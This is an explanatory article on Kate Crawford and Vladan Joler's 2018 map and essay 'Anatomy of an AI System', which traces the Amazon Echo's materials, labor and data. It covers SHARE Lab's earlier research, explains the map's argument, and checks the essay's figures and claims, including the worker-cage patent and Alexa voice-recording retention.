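# Anatomy of an AI System: Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's Map of the Amazon Echo

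## Who made the map, and what work did it grow out of?

*Anatomy of an AI System* is a large diagram with an essay in 21 parts. Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of artificial intelligence, and Vladan Joler, a Serbian artist and data investigator, published it in September 2018. The work traces the minerals, human work and data behind one consumer product, the Amazon Echo, from the mine to the waste dump.

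The Echo is a smart speaker, a plastic cylinder with seven microphones and a ring of light around its upper rim. The owner says "Alexa" and then makes a request, such as playing a song, telling the time or turning on the hall lights. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, runs mostly in Amazon's data centers. The device sends the recording there through the home router and the internet provider. Software then turns the speech into text, works out the request and sends back a spoken answer or an instruction to a device such as a lamp. *Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) describes how the system assesses each reply by what the user does next, and this feedback helps to train it. If the user repeats or rewords the question, the reply probably failed; if a light comes on or a purchase goes through, it probably worked.

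Voice assistants were a new subject for Joler, but he had spent several years mapping systems that no outsider could see in full, and the Echo map draws heavily on those earlier maps.

### SHARE Foundation and SHARE Lab

Joler and a group of colleagues created SHARE Foundation in 2011. *Quantification Madness*, a January 2018 interview, covers its early history (Joler and Minichbauer, 2018). The founders were reacting against the optimism about the internet at the time, and they began by organizing festivals and conferences for internet activists, some with up to 2,000 participants. They later concluded that bringing people together did little to build the capacity to deal with actual problems, so they started recruiting lawyers, media theorists and people with a background in cyber forensics instead. Investigative journalists and independent online media in Serbia and the wider region were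 under attack at the time, and the Foundation gave them legal help and worked out how the attacks had happened. Joler likened this to an emergency Red Cross service for cyberspace.

Running such an organization took a lot of time, much of it spent on funding applications. Some members wanted to do more research and formed a group for it, which became SHARE Lab.

SHARE Lab started by studying cables and routers in *Invisible Infrastructures* (2015), a series of studies of the internet as people in Serbia use it. For the main map, the researchers collected the ranges of addresses that belonged to Serbian internet providers and ran Nmap, a standard network tool that sends messages toward each address and records the machines they pass through. This gave them about 300,000 addresses across 30 providers. Most layout software could not handle that many, so they removed the end points and the noise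 and kept 4,067 nodes, the routers and servers at the core of the national network.

The Foundation put the maps to practical use early on. In December 2014 the Serbian government proposed a gambling law that would have made internet providers block unapproved betting sites at their own expense. Petrovski, who worked at the Foundation as a forensics specialist, explains in *Mapping the Internet Infrastructure in Serbia* how it used the maps to estimate what equipment each provider would have to buy. At the state-owned Telekom Serbia, nearly all the main routers were connected to just two servers, so powerful filters would have to be installed there. Petrovski acknowledges that the method was not fully accurate. The government withdrew the proposal after the Foundation's media campaign, though it is hard to tell how much the cost estimates contributed.

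The Lab followed the data further in other studies in the series. Of the 100 websites that people in Serbia visited most, only 27 were hosted in Serbia, and about half of the traffic in the Lab's sample passed through Frankfurt. On the 50 most popular sites, the Lab counted an average of seven third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognize the same browser from one site to the next. Google had trackers on 90 percent of these sites, Facebook on 46 percent and Amazon on 10 percent. The Lab also went through about 2,000 pages of official documents on state access to metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. It found that one mobile carrier was sending its users' metadata to the Serbian security agency every day, without legal grounds. In the study of trackers, three years before the Echo essay, the Lab described people's online habits as a form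 of unpaid labor.

The Lab next examined what someone could learn from metadata. In 2015 hackers leaked nearly 400 gigabytes of internal data from Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold surveillance software to governments. According to Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that had been studying the company since 2012, the leak confirmed sales to Ethiopia, Sudan and Saudi Arabia, among others. That October SHARE Lab published an analysis of the email headers, but not the message text, from around 60 of the company's accounts. The headers gave the sender, recipient, time, subject line and in some cases the sender's network address.

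The Lab used counts of who wrote to whom to draw a plausible chart of the organization, and counts of emails by hour to study individuals' habits. One senior figure, whom the Lab called Mr. D, sent the most email around four in the morning. This pattern changed for a week in September 2014, when he was in Singapore. Some of the best finds came from the subject lines of emails from a travel agency, which routinely put passengers' names and airport codes there. The Lab admitted that it is debatable whether subject lines count as metadata.

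SHARE Lab's *Browsing Histories* (2017) applies the same approach to a Swiss journalist assigned to expose his own private life. During a week in Berlin in 2016, the researchers took two months of web addresses from his browser. They found his name within minutes because Facebook's real-name policy ties profile pages to actual people. His Google searches revealed his interests, and an Airbnb page had a picture of the bed he slept in. His map searches were harder to interpret, since a person may look up places he only wishes he were going to.

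### Facebook Algorithmic Factory

The researchers had the raw data in both of those cases, but they did not have it for Facebook. Joler and Petrovski wanted to see whether an independent group could audit the company's algorithms from outside, and in August 2016 they published the result as three linked texts and a map under the title *Facebook Algorithmic Factory*. They treated Facebook as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs outsiders can see but whose inner workings are hidden. They planned to list everything that goes in and comes out, and then work out what must happen in between.

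SHARE Foundation's *Immaterial Labour and Data Harvesting* (2016) covers the data that Facebook takes in. Joler and Petrovski read Facebook's data policy, listed every field that a user could fill in, and reused their own earlier work on trackers and phone permissions. Some of the data comes from what people do on Facebook and what they enter in their profiles. Other data comes from their phones and computers, from sister companies such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and from data brokers, which at the time supplied records such as purchases made with store loyalty cards.

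All of this feeds what Facebook calls the social graph, which SHARE Foundation's *Human Data Banks and Algorithmic Labour* (2016) describes in detail. A graph is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Users, photos, places, groups and events are all nodes, with no hierarchy among them. When somebody likes a photo, Facebook adds an edge of the type "like" between that person and that photo. If the photo also has a location and two other people tagged in it, the graph now connects all three people to one another and to the place. The Lab identified separate databases behind the graph for actions, content, links and profile information.

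SHARE Lab's *Quantified Lives on Discount*, the third text, pairs Facebook's advertising categories with the algorithms that could have produced them. For example, the Facebook app on a phone reports the phone's location. According to one patent, an algorithm looks at these locations hour by hour over a longer period, finds the places that recur at the same hour on the same weekday, and labels them as home, work, the gym or the Saturday market. Facebook's advertising tool lets advertisers pay to reach commuters, or people who came back from a trip within the last two weeks. Another patent covers guessing a user's household income from job history, education, purchases and even the brands visible in uploaded photos, and the Lab matched it with the option to target people by income. On this reading, Facebook sells profiles made from users' posts and pictures.

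The middle of the map is based mostly on patents. Joler and Petrovski found about 8,000 of them in public databases and supplemented them with the documentation that Facebook gave to outside developers. This approach is ingenious, but a patent only proves that a company thought of a method and wanted to own it, not that the company ever used it. The Lab also estimates that patents become public about two years after filing, and by then the company may have replaced the technique. The researchers relied on their own assumptions to draw the lines between targeting categories and data sources. The link is obvious for gender, which users type in, but it is a guess for a category like "ethnic affinity". The two ends of the map, which come from Facebook's own policies and advertising tool, are much better supported than the middle.

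The group turned to patents as a fallback. It had originally planned to run controlled measurements, changing one input and watching what changed in the output. Joler told Minichbauer that the group gave this up because it could not get a clean test environment. Visiting a single website already contaminates the test, and so many kinds of data flow in at once that outsiders cannot tell which of them caused what. A proper audit would also need more data scientists and AI researchers than any independent group could pay for, while Facebook could hire the best of them.

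In the same interview, Joler called the Facebook map "more of a symbolic map" than a precise one, because its parts date from different times and the process as a whole had probably never looked the way the map shows it. He thought it was useful for grasping how complex the system was, but much less useful as a statement of fact. In 2016, he and Petrovski had already compared their map to those of early cartographers working without instruments. They added that even this comparison might be too optimistic, because Facebook's algorithms change every day, unlike coastlines.

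Joler had also come to doubt algorithmic transparency as a goal. He thought that anyone who reverse-engineered the system would end up describing something that no longer existed. He also questioned who would benefit from transparency. A web search for Facebook's algorithms mostly turned up marketing agencies trying to game them, and he expected that full disclosure would make it easier for a company like Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, to target voters. He said this in January 2018, when the Echo project was already under way.

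The Facebook research also used an economic scheme that the Lab took from Marx, in which workers apply tools to raw materials to make a product. In an industrial society, the workers are human and the tools are factories and machines. At Facebook, Joler and Petrovski argued, people supply the raw material and algorithms do the work. But they also counted users' scrolling and liking as free labor, which they estimated at more than 300 million hours a day (a billion users at a little over 20 minutes each). The two claims are hard to reconcile, and the Echo essay deals with this by describing the user as a hybrid of consumer, resource, worker and product.

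The other idea comes from *The Human Fabric of the Facebook Pyramid* (2017), the last investigation on SHARE Lab's dated list before the Echo project began. The researchers mapped the careers of 1,000 Facebook employees from their LinkedIn profiles, along with the biographies of the company's board and management. They saw a well-paid elite, and for contrast they quoted the media scholar Christian Fuchs on the other people who work for the digital industry: slave laborers in mines, hardware assemblers, and poorly protected workers who take apart electronic waste. The Lab did not follow this up at the time, but the Echo map covers much the same kinds of work.

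### The retreat and the publication

Crawford came from the academic side. In 2018 she and Meredith Whittaker were co-directors of the AI Now Institute, a New York University research center on the social implications of AI, which Crawford had co-founded. London's Victoria and Albert Museum lists her other posts in its catalogue entry, V&A's *Anatomy of an AI System*: Distinguished Research Professor at the same university, chair of a World Economic Forum network on AI and connected devices, and Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research. Microsoft had its own voice assistant, Cortana, and competed with Amazon in cloud computing, so Crawford worked for a rival of the company whose product she was criticizing. She and Joler gave her Microsoft post in the first note of the printed edition, and their essay names Microsoft alongside Amazon and Google as one of the "cloud superpowers". She was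 as skeptical about transparency as Joler. She had written a paper with Mike Ananny on its limits as an ideal, and the essay repeats the point that openness does little without real choice and corporate accountability.

Crawford and Joler developed the idea at a retreat in the summer of 2017. Michelle Thorne and Jon Rogers of the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, invited them and commissioned the work through Mozilla's Open IoT Studio, a program on the "internet of things" (everyday objects with a network connection). The Studio was already planning work on voice, and in a poster from June of that year, Thorne, Rogers and Skelly (2017) announced a feature on the voice-enabled internet, with a film and data visualizations. Crawford later told Ethan Zuckerman, in an interview for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, that the project started when she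 and Joler were talking about Siri, Cortana and Alexa and asked themselves what goes into making such a system. They began with the Echo, on a small piece of paper.

SHARE Lab and the AI Now Institute published the map and essay online, dated September 7, 2018, a day after a display at the V&A opened. The museum's catalogue lists four forms of the work: the website, a digital publication, a printed publication and the digital map. SHARE Foundation published the printed edition in Novi Sad, the Serbian city where Joler taught at the Academy of Arts. It has 15 pages, each 42 centimeters tall, and had a print run of 1,000 copies. The wording of its essay differs in places from the online version.

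Much of the Echo map resembles SHARE Lab's earlier work. The stretch between living room and data center, with its home router, internet providers and exchange points, covers the same subjects as the 2015 infrastructure studies. Marx's scheme of labor and product and the idea of the user as an unpaid worker both carry over from the Facebook research. In his interview with Minichbauer, Joler had already used the phrase "affinity to infinity", borrowed from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, and described how software decides where goods are shelved in Amazon's warehouses. Both reappear as asides in the essay. Patents play a smaller part in the essay than in the Facebook research. Joler and Petrovski had used them to reconstruct Facebook's algorithms, while the essay uses an Amazon patent, for a cage that would carry a worker through a warehouse, to illustrate how the company might treat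 its staff.

The biggest change from the Facebook map was the object being mapped. The Facebook map starts where data enters the system. The Echo is a physical device whose materials have to be mined and smelted before it is assembled, shipped and eventually thrown away, so Crawford and Joler extended the map back to the ore and forward to the dump. In the laborer's place, where the Facebook map had algorithms, the Echo map shows miners, assembly workers and sailors, next to a scale of average incomes. SHARE Lab could trace a data packet from its own office but had no comparable way to follow a shipment of cobalt, so for most of what lies outside the internet, Crawford and Joler relied on reports by journalists, campaign groups and the companies themselves.

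## What does the map show, and what does the essay argue?

Crawford and Joler's map is an exploded view, a drawing that separates an object's parts to show how they fit together, as in a repair manual. It covers everything an Amazon Echo depends on. The speaker takes up little of the sheet, and mines, factories, cables, data centers and dumps fill most of it. Crawford and Joler describe the whole as the birth, life and death of a single Echo.

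### Reading the map

Read from left to right, the map begins and ends with the Earth. The lower left corner shows geological processes forming the elements. Miners dig up the ore, smelters and refiners turn it into metal, and traders sell the metal to component manufacturers. Other workers assemble the components into an Echo, and distributors get it to the buyer. Ships, trains and trucks connect these stages, which run up the left side of the map. Disposal runs down the right side. Discarded devices go to formal recycling companies or to informal street collectors and dismantlers, who take out the components, metals and plastics they can sell. The rest ends up in landfill or an incinerator, and the map ends with another geological process and the Earth.

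The top of the map shows a person speaking to the Echo, and the bottom shows the stock of human knowledge that companies use as training data, the recordings, texts and images from which a machine learning system learns. Crawford and Joler think this use of training data is a key difference between AI and other consumer technology. A toaster also needs mines, factories and ships, but nobody has to collect huge numbers of photographs and conversations to make it work.

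A large round chart at the bottom lists the kinds of data that people and institutions collect. One half covers human bodies and behavior, with entries such as fingerprints, school grades, credit histories and border records. The other half covers things people have made, from Wikipedia and library catalogs to home videos on VHS. A separate list of the workers who prepare and label such data includes research scientists, student volunteers, and crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for tiny sums. Algorithms have their own entry under "non-human labour".

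A few symbols recur across the map. Dollar signs mark the owners who take a profit at each stage of production. Exclamation marks point to lists of hazards and issues, such as cave-ins, floods and gas explosions at the mine and contact with molten metal at the smelter. The list for the internet's cables and routers includes surveillance, data retention, energy consumption and sharks, which the map doesn't explain. A "home border" marks where a signal leaves the house, and a "corporate border" marks where it enters a company's property.

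The column on the far left shows approximate average monthly incomes on a scale from zero to 16,200 dollars. Underground miners in Congo, e-waste workers in India and the unpaid users of digital services are at or near the bottom. Foxconn assembly workers in China and Amazon warehouse workers in the United States are higher, and American engineers, managers and chief executives fill the upper part. Underground miners are listed separately for Congo, China, the United States and Canada, so readers can compare pay for the same job across countries. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, is not on the scale. Crawford and Joler put his income at 275 million dollars a day in early 2018, and the column would have to be about 500,000 times as tall to include him.

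Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, classifies the map as critical cartography, which traces how social, technological, economic and political systems depend on one another. The description is fair, since the map shows wages, chip layouts and water pollution side by side.

### The path of a command

The essay opens with a scene from a 2017 Amazon advertisement, in which a woman carrying a sleeping child says "Alexa, turn on the hall lights". Readers can follow that command on the map from one stage to the next.

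The microphones pick up her voice, and the Echo sends the recording to the home router. From there it leaves the home and enters her internet provider's network. Providers hand traffic to one another at internet exchange points, which are buildings full of routers and switches. Some traffic also passes through submarine cables. The map gives their number as about 300 and their total length as 900,000 kilometers. It also shows one in cross-section, with polyethylene, steel wire, copper or aluminum, and petroleum jelly around the optical fibers.

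The recording then crosses a corporate border into an Amazon data center, where software called Alexa Voice Service processes it. The software first turns the sound into text, then works out the intent, or the action the user wants, which here is to switch on the hall lights. It then passes the request to a skill, a program that handles one type of task. Amazon writes some skills, and outside developers write others with a kit that Amazon supplies. A different request might go on to another company's service, and the map gives Bing, Wikipedia and Weather.com as examples. Finally, text-to-speech software produces the reply, "OK", which travels back over the same networks to the Echo.

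The light comes on, and the woman nods and carries the child upstairs. The system can count that as a success, since she did not have to ask again. The map also shows voice recordings like hers going into Amazon's storage and then into training datasets. It depicts a cluster of 80 machines with graphics processors using more than 20,000 hours of tagged content to train a neural network, the part of the software that learns from examples. Every second, each machine sends its changes to all the others. Updates from this training go back into the service that handles the next command. The map labels the training "closed" and its results "unverified and unaudited".

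Crawford and Joler compare an internet packet travelling to an Echo with a cargo container moving through the supply chain. They say the standard container made it possible to run the planet as one factory, which is the subject of the left side of the map.

### The production triangle

A triangle repeats throughout the physical side of the map, with corners for labor power, the means of production, and the product. At a mine, the miner supplies the labor power, the means of production are the ground and the tools, and the product is ore. The map also shows an owner, who takes the profit, and the waste the work leaves behind.

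The scheme comes from Marx by way of Christian Fuchs. SHARE Lab had already quoted Fuchs's account of exploited digital workers in its study of Facebook's employees. Fuchs and Sevignani (2013), in *What is Digital Labour?*, call the scheme the "Hegelian-Marxist dialectical triangle of the work process". In the map's caption, labor power is the "subject", the means of production are the "object", and the product is the "subject-object". Fuchs and Sandoval, in *Digital Workers of the World Unite!*, explain that a product combines the worker's effort with the material that the worker has changed. They also distinguish work, which people do in every society, from labor, which people perform when somebody else controls their effort, tools, materials or what they make. Because the map includes owners, its triangles represent labor.

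Each product becomes the raw material for the next stage. A smelter turns ore into metal, and a component manufacturer turns the metal into parts. On the map these look like separate steps in a row, but Crawford and Joler acknowledge that each later triangle in a sense contains the earlier ones. A finished chip contains metal that somebody had to mine and smelt, so it also contains the miner's labor.

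Crawford and Joler use the Sierpinski triangle to picture this. It is made by joining the midpoints of a triangle's sides to form four smaller triangles, removing the middle one, and repeating the process on each triangle that remains. Each corner of the finished figure is a smaller copy of the whole. In the essay's version, the smallest triangle contains the miner and the ore. The next covers metal processing, and a larger one covers component manufacturing. The largest is the Echo, with Bezos at the top.

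Mollema reads the fractal as a way to represent scale. The match is loose, since real production does not split into three identical parts at every level, and the essay's figure has a smallest triangle, which a true Sierpinski figure does not. But unlike a straight row, the fractal can show that the miner's drill and the smelter's furnace are products too, each with its own mines and factories behind it.

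The map uses the same triangle for a miner and for someone talking to a speaker, which requires a very broad idea of labor. That idea also comes from Fuchs. Fuchs and Sandoval begin with six workers. One is Muhanga, an enslaved miner in Congo who digs for cassiterite, a mineral used in phones and laptops. Another is Lu, who assembles devices at Foxconn and described 12-hour days with one day off in every 13. A third is Bob, a software engineer at Google. Fuchs and Sandoval count all six as digital workers because digital media depend on their work, and they count social media users for the same reason. They cite the cultural theorist Raymond Williams, who considered the piano maker, the composer and the pianist all cultural workers.

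David Hesmondhalgh, who studies the cultural industries, does not accept such a wide definition. He limits cultural work to people who create symbols and texts, and warns that a broader category loses sight of what is special about communication. It is also hard to tell how much of a mine's labor is digital, because a mine sells to many industries. Fuchs and Sandoval reply that this could be worked out from its sales figures. Crawford and Joler adopt the broad definition but do not try to calculate what share of any mine's output ends up in an Echo.

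### Materials, labor and data together

The essay's central claim is that nobody can understand an AI system by looking at its materials, labor or data alone. It says the three are connected by extractivism, an economy built on taking resources out of a place or a population.

Mezzadra and Neilson (2017), in *On the multiple frontiers of extraction*, supply the broader definition of extraction that this argument needs. In the literal sense, extraction is the forced removal of raw materials and living things from the earth. They extend it to any case in which capital draws on something outside itself that it did not create, including the ways people cooperate and socialize. People's everyday activity produces large amounts of data, which companies search for and collect. On this view, the lithium under a Bolivian salt flat and a voice in a living room can both be extracted, because a company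 can take either from outside itself and turn it into profit. Extraction also requires labor, and both texts recall the slaves of the European empires, the workers on Malayan rubber plantations and the Indigenous people forced into Bolivian silver mines.

Mezzadra and Neilson are more cautious about the word "extractivism" than the essay suggests. They find it too closely tied to mines and plantations to name present-day capitalism, and they give logistics and finance comparable weight to extraction. The map covers logistics at length but shows little of finance beyond the dollar signs.

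The essay takes its time scale from the media theorist Jussi Parikka, who proposes thinking of media as extensions of the Earth rather than of the human senses, as Marshall McLuhan had described them. The elements in a router or a microphone took billions of years to form, while the average smartphone, according to the essay, lasts 4.7 years. For this reason, the map starts and ends in the Earth's crust rather than at the factory.

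Crawford and Joler compare the Echo's user to the chimera, the Greek monster made of several animals, because she is at once a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product. She is a consumer because she bought the device. She is a resource because Amazon collects and keeps her commands to add to its stock of recorded speech. She is a worker because her reactions show whether Alexa's answers were any good, and nobody pays her for this, which is why users appear in the income column. Crawford and Joler say least about how she is a product, and the closest the map comes is a note that calls the user an "object of analysis and targeting".

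She sees almost none of this from her living room. The Echo has a smooth plastic shell, and Amazon warns owners that opening it voids the warranty. The essay presents a talking statue designed by the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher in 1673 as a forerunner of the Echo. A spiral tube would carry conversations from a public square to the statue's mouth in an aristocrat's private rooms, without the speakers knowing they were overheard or the listeners knowing how the statue spoke.

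### The supply chain as a black box

Crawford and Joler had both previously studied algorithms as black boxes. In this essay they argue that the manufacture of an Echo is also a black box. Component makers buy from refineries, refineries from smelters, and smelters from traders, who deal with both legal and illegal mines. Many smelters also mix new ore with recycled metal, which makes the metal's origin nearly impossible to trace. Crawford and Joler point out that even Intel needed years to trace a single metal through its own suppliers, and conclude that outsiders have a much harder task.

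They apply the same doubt to their own work. They call a full accounting of the costs "almost impossible" and describe the map as "only the barest anatomical outline", with many more layers of suppliers underneath. They add that differences in income are just one possible way to represent the inequality in the system. The printed edition ends with a warning that the true scale is too complex, and too obscured by intellectual property law, "to fully grasp". The online version is slightly more hopeful, ruling out full understanding only "in the moment". The map reflects these limits, since for most stages of production it names a type of business, such as smelters or component manufacturers, rather than a particular company.

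### Enclosure and the limits of transparency

The bottom of the map shows human knowledge becoming training data, which the essay describes as a form of enclosure. Enclosure originally meant fencing off land that villagers had used in common and making it private property. Vandana Shiva, an Indian writer and environmental activist, writes that land and forests were enclosed first, then water, and then biodiversity and knowledge, through patents and other intellectual property rights. Crawford and Joler argue that companies are now using machine learning to enclose whole fields of human knowing, feeling and action.

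Their main example is the Royal Free hospital in London, which in 2015 gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, access to the records of 1.6 million patients. Such data may remain publicly owned, but the company can own a model trained on it. The comparison with land is not exact, because a hospital still has its records after someone copies them, while villagers lost the use of a fenced field. Crawford and Joler worry that a public health service could come to rely on private systems built from its own patients' data, and that these systems could replace some of its local experts.

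Crawford and Joler also object to what the models learn. Their example is AVA, a collection of labeled video clips in which women appear mostly under "playing with children" and men under "kicking a person". A company that trains its software on such clips builds old stereotypes into new products.

Companies track their users in almost every interaction, while users can find out very little about the companies. The essay cites Greenpeace's complaint that Amazon's cloud division, alone among the big providers, refused to publish basic facts about its energy use. Crawford and Joler, both already skeptical of transparency, argue that disclosure without choice and accountability does not change the balance of power. They give free software as an example. Anyone can download TensorFlow, Google's machine learning toolkit, but a handful of companies still control the large datasets that make such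 tools powerful.

This is an awkward position for Crawford and Joler, whose map is meant to make hidden things visible. They answer that people have to grasp the scale of these systems before they can govern them, and they offer the map only as a beginning. The essay proposes no law or campaign. The closest thing to a remedy is in small print on the map, where a list of issues for the Echo includes the right to repair, open schematics and diagnostic tools.

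## How well do its facts and figures hold up?

Crawford and Joler worked from published material. Their essay's 53 notes cite books, academic articles, press reports, company statements, an Amazon patent, and reports by groups such as Amnesty International and Greenpeace. They report no visits to mines or factories and no data from inside Amazon. They include a schematic drawing of an Echo Dot, a smaller speaker than the one the essay follows, but do not report taking an Echo apart.

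Much of the essay's evidence concerns companies other than Amazon. Its details about supply chains come from Intel, Philips, Dell and Apple. The essay traces tin from two Indonesian islands through solder makers to Foxconn, which also assembled devices for Amazon, so this evidence comes fairly close to an Echo. It does not trace cobalt and rare earths nearly as far along the supply chain.

### Connections and quantities

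The map does not show how much ore, energy or labor is used for one Echo. This matters because the Echo shares almost everything on the map with other products. A submarine cable, for example, carries the traffic of millions of people, and a single voice command uses a tiny fraction of its capacity. Crawford and Joler write that the resources behind a command are "many magnitudes greater" than the effort of flicking a switch, but they give no calculation or source.

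"Anatomy of an AI System" reports that refining one ton of rare earths, a group of metals common in electronics, produces 75,000 liters of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue, but it doesn't give the amount of these metals in an Echo. If we assume one gram per speaker, refining it would produce 75 milliliters of acidic water and one gram of residue. For a hundred million speakers, the totals would be 7.5 million liters and 100 tons. The per-speaker and total amounts leave very different impressions, though both are consistent with the essay's figures.

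A life-cycle assessment does this kind of division. It counts one product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal, and Amazon now publishes the carbon part for its devices. Amazon's *Product Sustainability Fact Sheet Echo Dot Max (2025 Release)* (2025) gives a total of 89 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Materials and manufacturing account for 22 percent (about 20 kilograms), transport for 5 percent, the speaker's electricity for 72 percent (about 64 kilograms), and disposal for less than 1 percent. The Echo Dot Max is a later model than the speaker on the map, and totals vary a lot between devices. Amazon's *Product Sustainability Fact Sheet Echo Pop* gives 42 kilograms, and its *Product Sustainability Fact Sheet Echo Show 21*, which covers a device with a large screen, gives 324.

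To get these numbers, Amazon multiplies the weight or area of each part in a device by a standard emission figure. For electricity, it multiplies the power the speaker draws in each mode, such as playing music or idling, by the hours it will probably spend in that mode over its life, and then by the average emissions per kilowatt-hour in the country of use. The Carbon Trust, a British certifier, reviews the results. Most of the emission figures for parts are industry averages rather than measurements from suppliers, and Amazon rates the accuracy of this stage as medium.

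Amazon's count of emissions covers the electricity that the speaker itself uses. It does not list the home router, the cables or the data centers where Alexa runs, which take up much of the map. It also leaves out wages and mining accidents, and disposal adds almost nothing to the total because the main harm from electronic waste is toxic rather than climatic. But in Amazon's assessment, the speaker's electricity use causes more than twice the emissions of mining, manufacturing and transport combined. Crawford and Joler nearly miss this, as their essay mentions only that the Echo is "wall-powered".

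Crawford and Joler's best defense is that the quantities are extremely hard to get. Intel has more than 19,000 suppliers in over 100 countries, and it needed more than four years to trace a single metal, tantalum, well enough to vouch for its microprocessors. Intel's aim was to use "conflict-free" tantalum, which can come from Congo as long as it does not finance armed groups, though the essay describes the aim as keeping out tantalum from Congo. Still, two outside researchers could hardly trace every material in an Echo. Even Amazon, which has the parts list, relies on industry averages. This difficulty justifies leaving figures out, but it does not excuse mistakes in the figures the essay gives.

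### Two sums

Crawford and Joler say a child working in a Congolese mine would need "more than 700,000 years" to earn what Jeff Bezos made in a day in early 2018, which they put at 275 million dollars. At one dollar a day, that would take 275 million days, or about 753,000 years, so their number of years is correct.

The comparison itself is less sound, because it sets a wage against a rise in wealth. The 275 million dollars comes from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, an estimate of what people's assets are worth, and most of Bezos's assets were Amazon shares, whose value can fall the next day. His salary was 81,840 dollars a year, which the child could earn in about 224 years, but that understates the gap because he became rich through his shares. The essay also gets the dates slightly wrong, giving the 275 million dollars as an average for the first five months of 2018 when the article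 it cites came out on May 2.

The other calculation concerns gutta-percha, a tree latex that insulated early submarine telegraph cables. According to the essay, a mature tree yielded around 300 grams, the first transatlantic cable needed around 250 tons, and "just one ton" took around 900,000 trees. These figures are inconsistent. At 900,000 trees a ton, the cable would have used up 225 million trees, but at 300 grams a tree, one ton takes about 3,300 trees and 250 tons take about 830,000. The 900,000 figure therefore roughly matches the number needed for the whole cable, and the essay overstates the number for one ton by a factor of about 270.

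The essay also describes the species, *Palaquium gutta*, as already extinct when the British banned harvesting in 1883, but it still grows in Southeast Asia. Dutch planters cultivated it on Java from the 1880s, and cable makers kept using gutta-percha until polyethylene replaced it around the middle of the 20th century. The essay is still right that a communications boom destroyed forests, as loggers stripped the tree from large parts of Malaya and Singapore.

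### Lithium, cobalt, ships and electricity

"Anatomy of an AI System" cites a 2010 article for its claim that the Salar de Uyuni, a Bolivian salt flat, holds 50 to 70 percent of the world's lithium reserves. Around that time, the US Geological Survey did put Bolivia at roughly half of a broad category called the "reserve base", but geologists have since found much more lithium elsewhere. The Survey's recent figures give Bolivia about a fifth of the world's identified resources, meaning all known deposits that might one day be worth mining. Reserves are the part that companies can mine profitably now, and the Survey lists none for Bolivia.

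Lithium is also an odd starting point for a speaker that plugs into the wall. Crawford and Joler link it to the Echo through an optional battery base. Bolivia was producing lithium only on a pilot scale in 2018, so even the lithium in that base almost certainly came from another country. The phones that run the Alexa app and the backup batteries in data centers are better reasons to include lithium on the map.

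Cobalt has the same problem, because the essay discusses it as a battery material. Amnesty's 2016 report describes children as young as seven in Congolese cobalt mining, but it gives their usual pay as one to two dollars a day. The essay uses the bottom of that range and applies it to workers in general. At two dollars a day, the 753,000 years fall to about 377,000. Amazon was not among the 16 multinational brands in Amnesty's report, and the essay offers no evidence that cobalt from these mines ended up in an Echo.

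The claim that one container ship can pollute as much as 50 million cars comes from a 2009 article in *The Guardian* and is about sulfur oxides. A very large ship emitted around 5,200 tons of them a year, and a car around 101 grams, which gives a ratio of about 51 million. Ships burned high-sulfur fuel, while car fuel contains hardly any sulfur. The ratio is far lower for carbon dioxide, so the essay's general word "pollution" is misleading. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, cut the sulfur limit for marine fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent, although ships that clean their exhaust may still burn the old fuel. Amazon estimates that ocean freight emits about 95 percent less carbon than air freight.

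Amazon has disclosed more about its energy use since Greenpeace's complaint in 2017. It published its first company-wide carbon footprint in 2019, followed by device footprints and some data center efficiency figures, which only show how much of a building's electricity reaches the computers. Amazon's *Devices* describes a 2020 commitment to address the electricity its devices use through new renewable energy projects. None of these disclosures gives the amount of electricity Alexa uses in the data centers, which is the figure needed for the map.

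### The worker cage

In the first week, Amazon's patent for a worker cage drew more press attention than any other detail. Crawford and Joler called it "an extraordinary illustration of worker alienation" and described a cage that "dictates and constrains" a worker's movements.

The patent, *System and method for transporting personnel within an active workspace* (Wurman, Barbehenn and colleagues, 2016), deals with a narrower problem. In some Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves across a floor that people normally stay off. Sometimes a robot breaks down or an item falls, and somebody has to go in. The company could stop every robot, which is safe but halts the work, or it could keep a whole path clear. The patent instead proposes putting the worker in an enclosed cabin on top of a robot. Software would plan that robot's route around the others, and robots with light beams could guard the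 area where the worker got out. A worker could also call for a ride to a distant restroom.

Crawford and Joler describe the drawing accurately but leave out its safety purpose. Their reading still has some basis in the text. One version has a tether that alerts the system if the worker goes too far from the cabin, and Wurman and colleagues care about maintaining production as well as keeping people safe.

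Amazon replied within days, after *The Seattle Times* wrote about the patent. Dave Clark, its head of operations, tweeted that "even bad ideas get submitted for patents" and that the company had never used the design and had no plans to. He also said that Amazon had developed a small vest that makes nearby robots stop (GeekWire). A spokeswoman called the speculation "misguided" (Shoot, 2018, *Amazon Got a Patent to Put Workers in Cages*) and said that Amazon files many forward-looking applications (CBS News, *Amazon's patent for caging workers was "bad" idea, exec admits*).

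The essay never claims that Amazon built the cage, but a reader could easily conclude that it was built. The cage patent is weak evidence about working conditions, for the same reason that patents were weak evidence in SHARE Lab's Facebook research. Shoot mentions better evidence, the criticism of conditions at Chinese factories that made Echo devices. The essay's notes do not cite any investigation of those factories.

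### Voice recordings

Crawford and Joler gave no source for their claim that Amazon keeps users' commands, but it is now one of the best-supported claims in the essay.

Amazon saves a recording of each request and makes a written transcript, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought a case against the company in 2023. According to a summary of the complaint by Clym, a privacy software company, Amazon by default kept the recordings and transcripts of adults and children indefinitely and used them to improve Alexa for everyone. When parents asked Amazon to delete what their children had said, it failed to remove all the transcripts. The FTC argued that children's recordings were especially useful for training because children speak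 differently from adults.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and the court order bars it from creating or improving products with recordings that users have asked it to delete. According to HIPAA Journal, the company disputed the claims and settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial.

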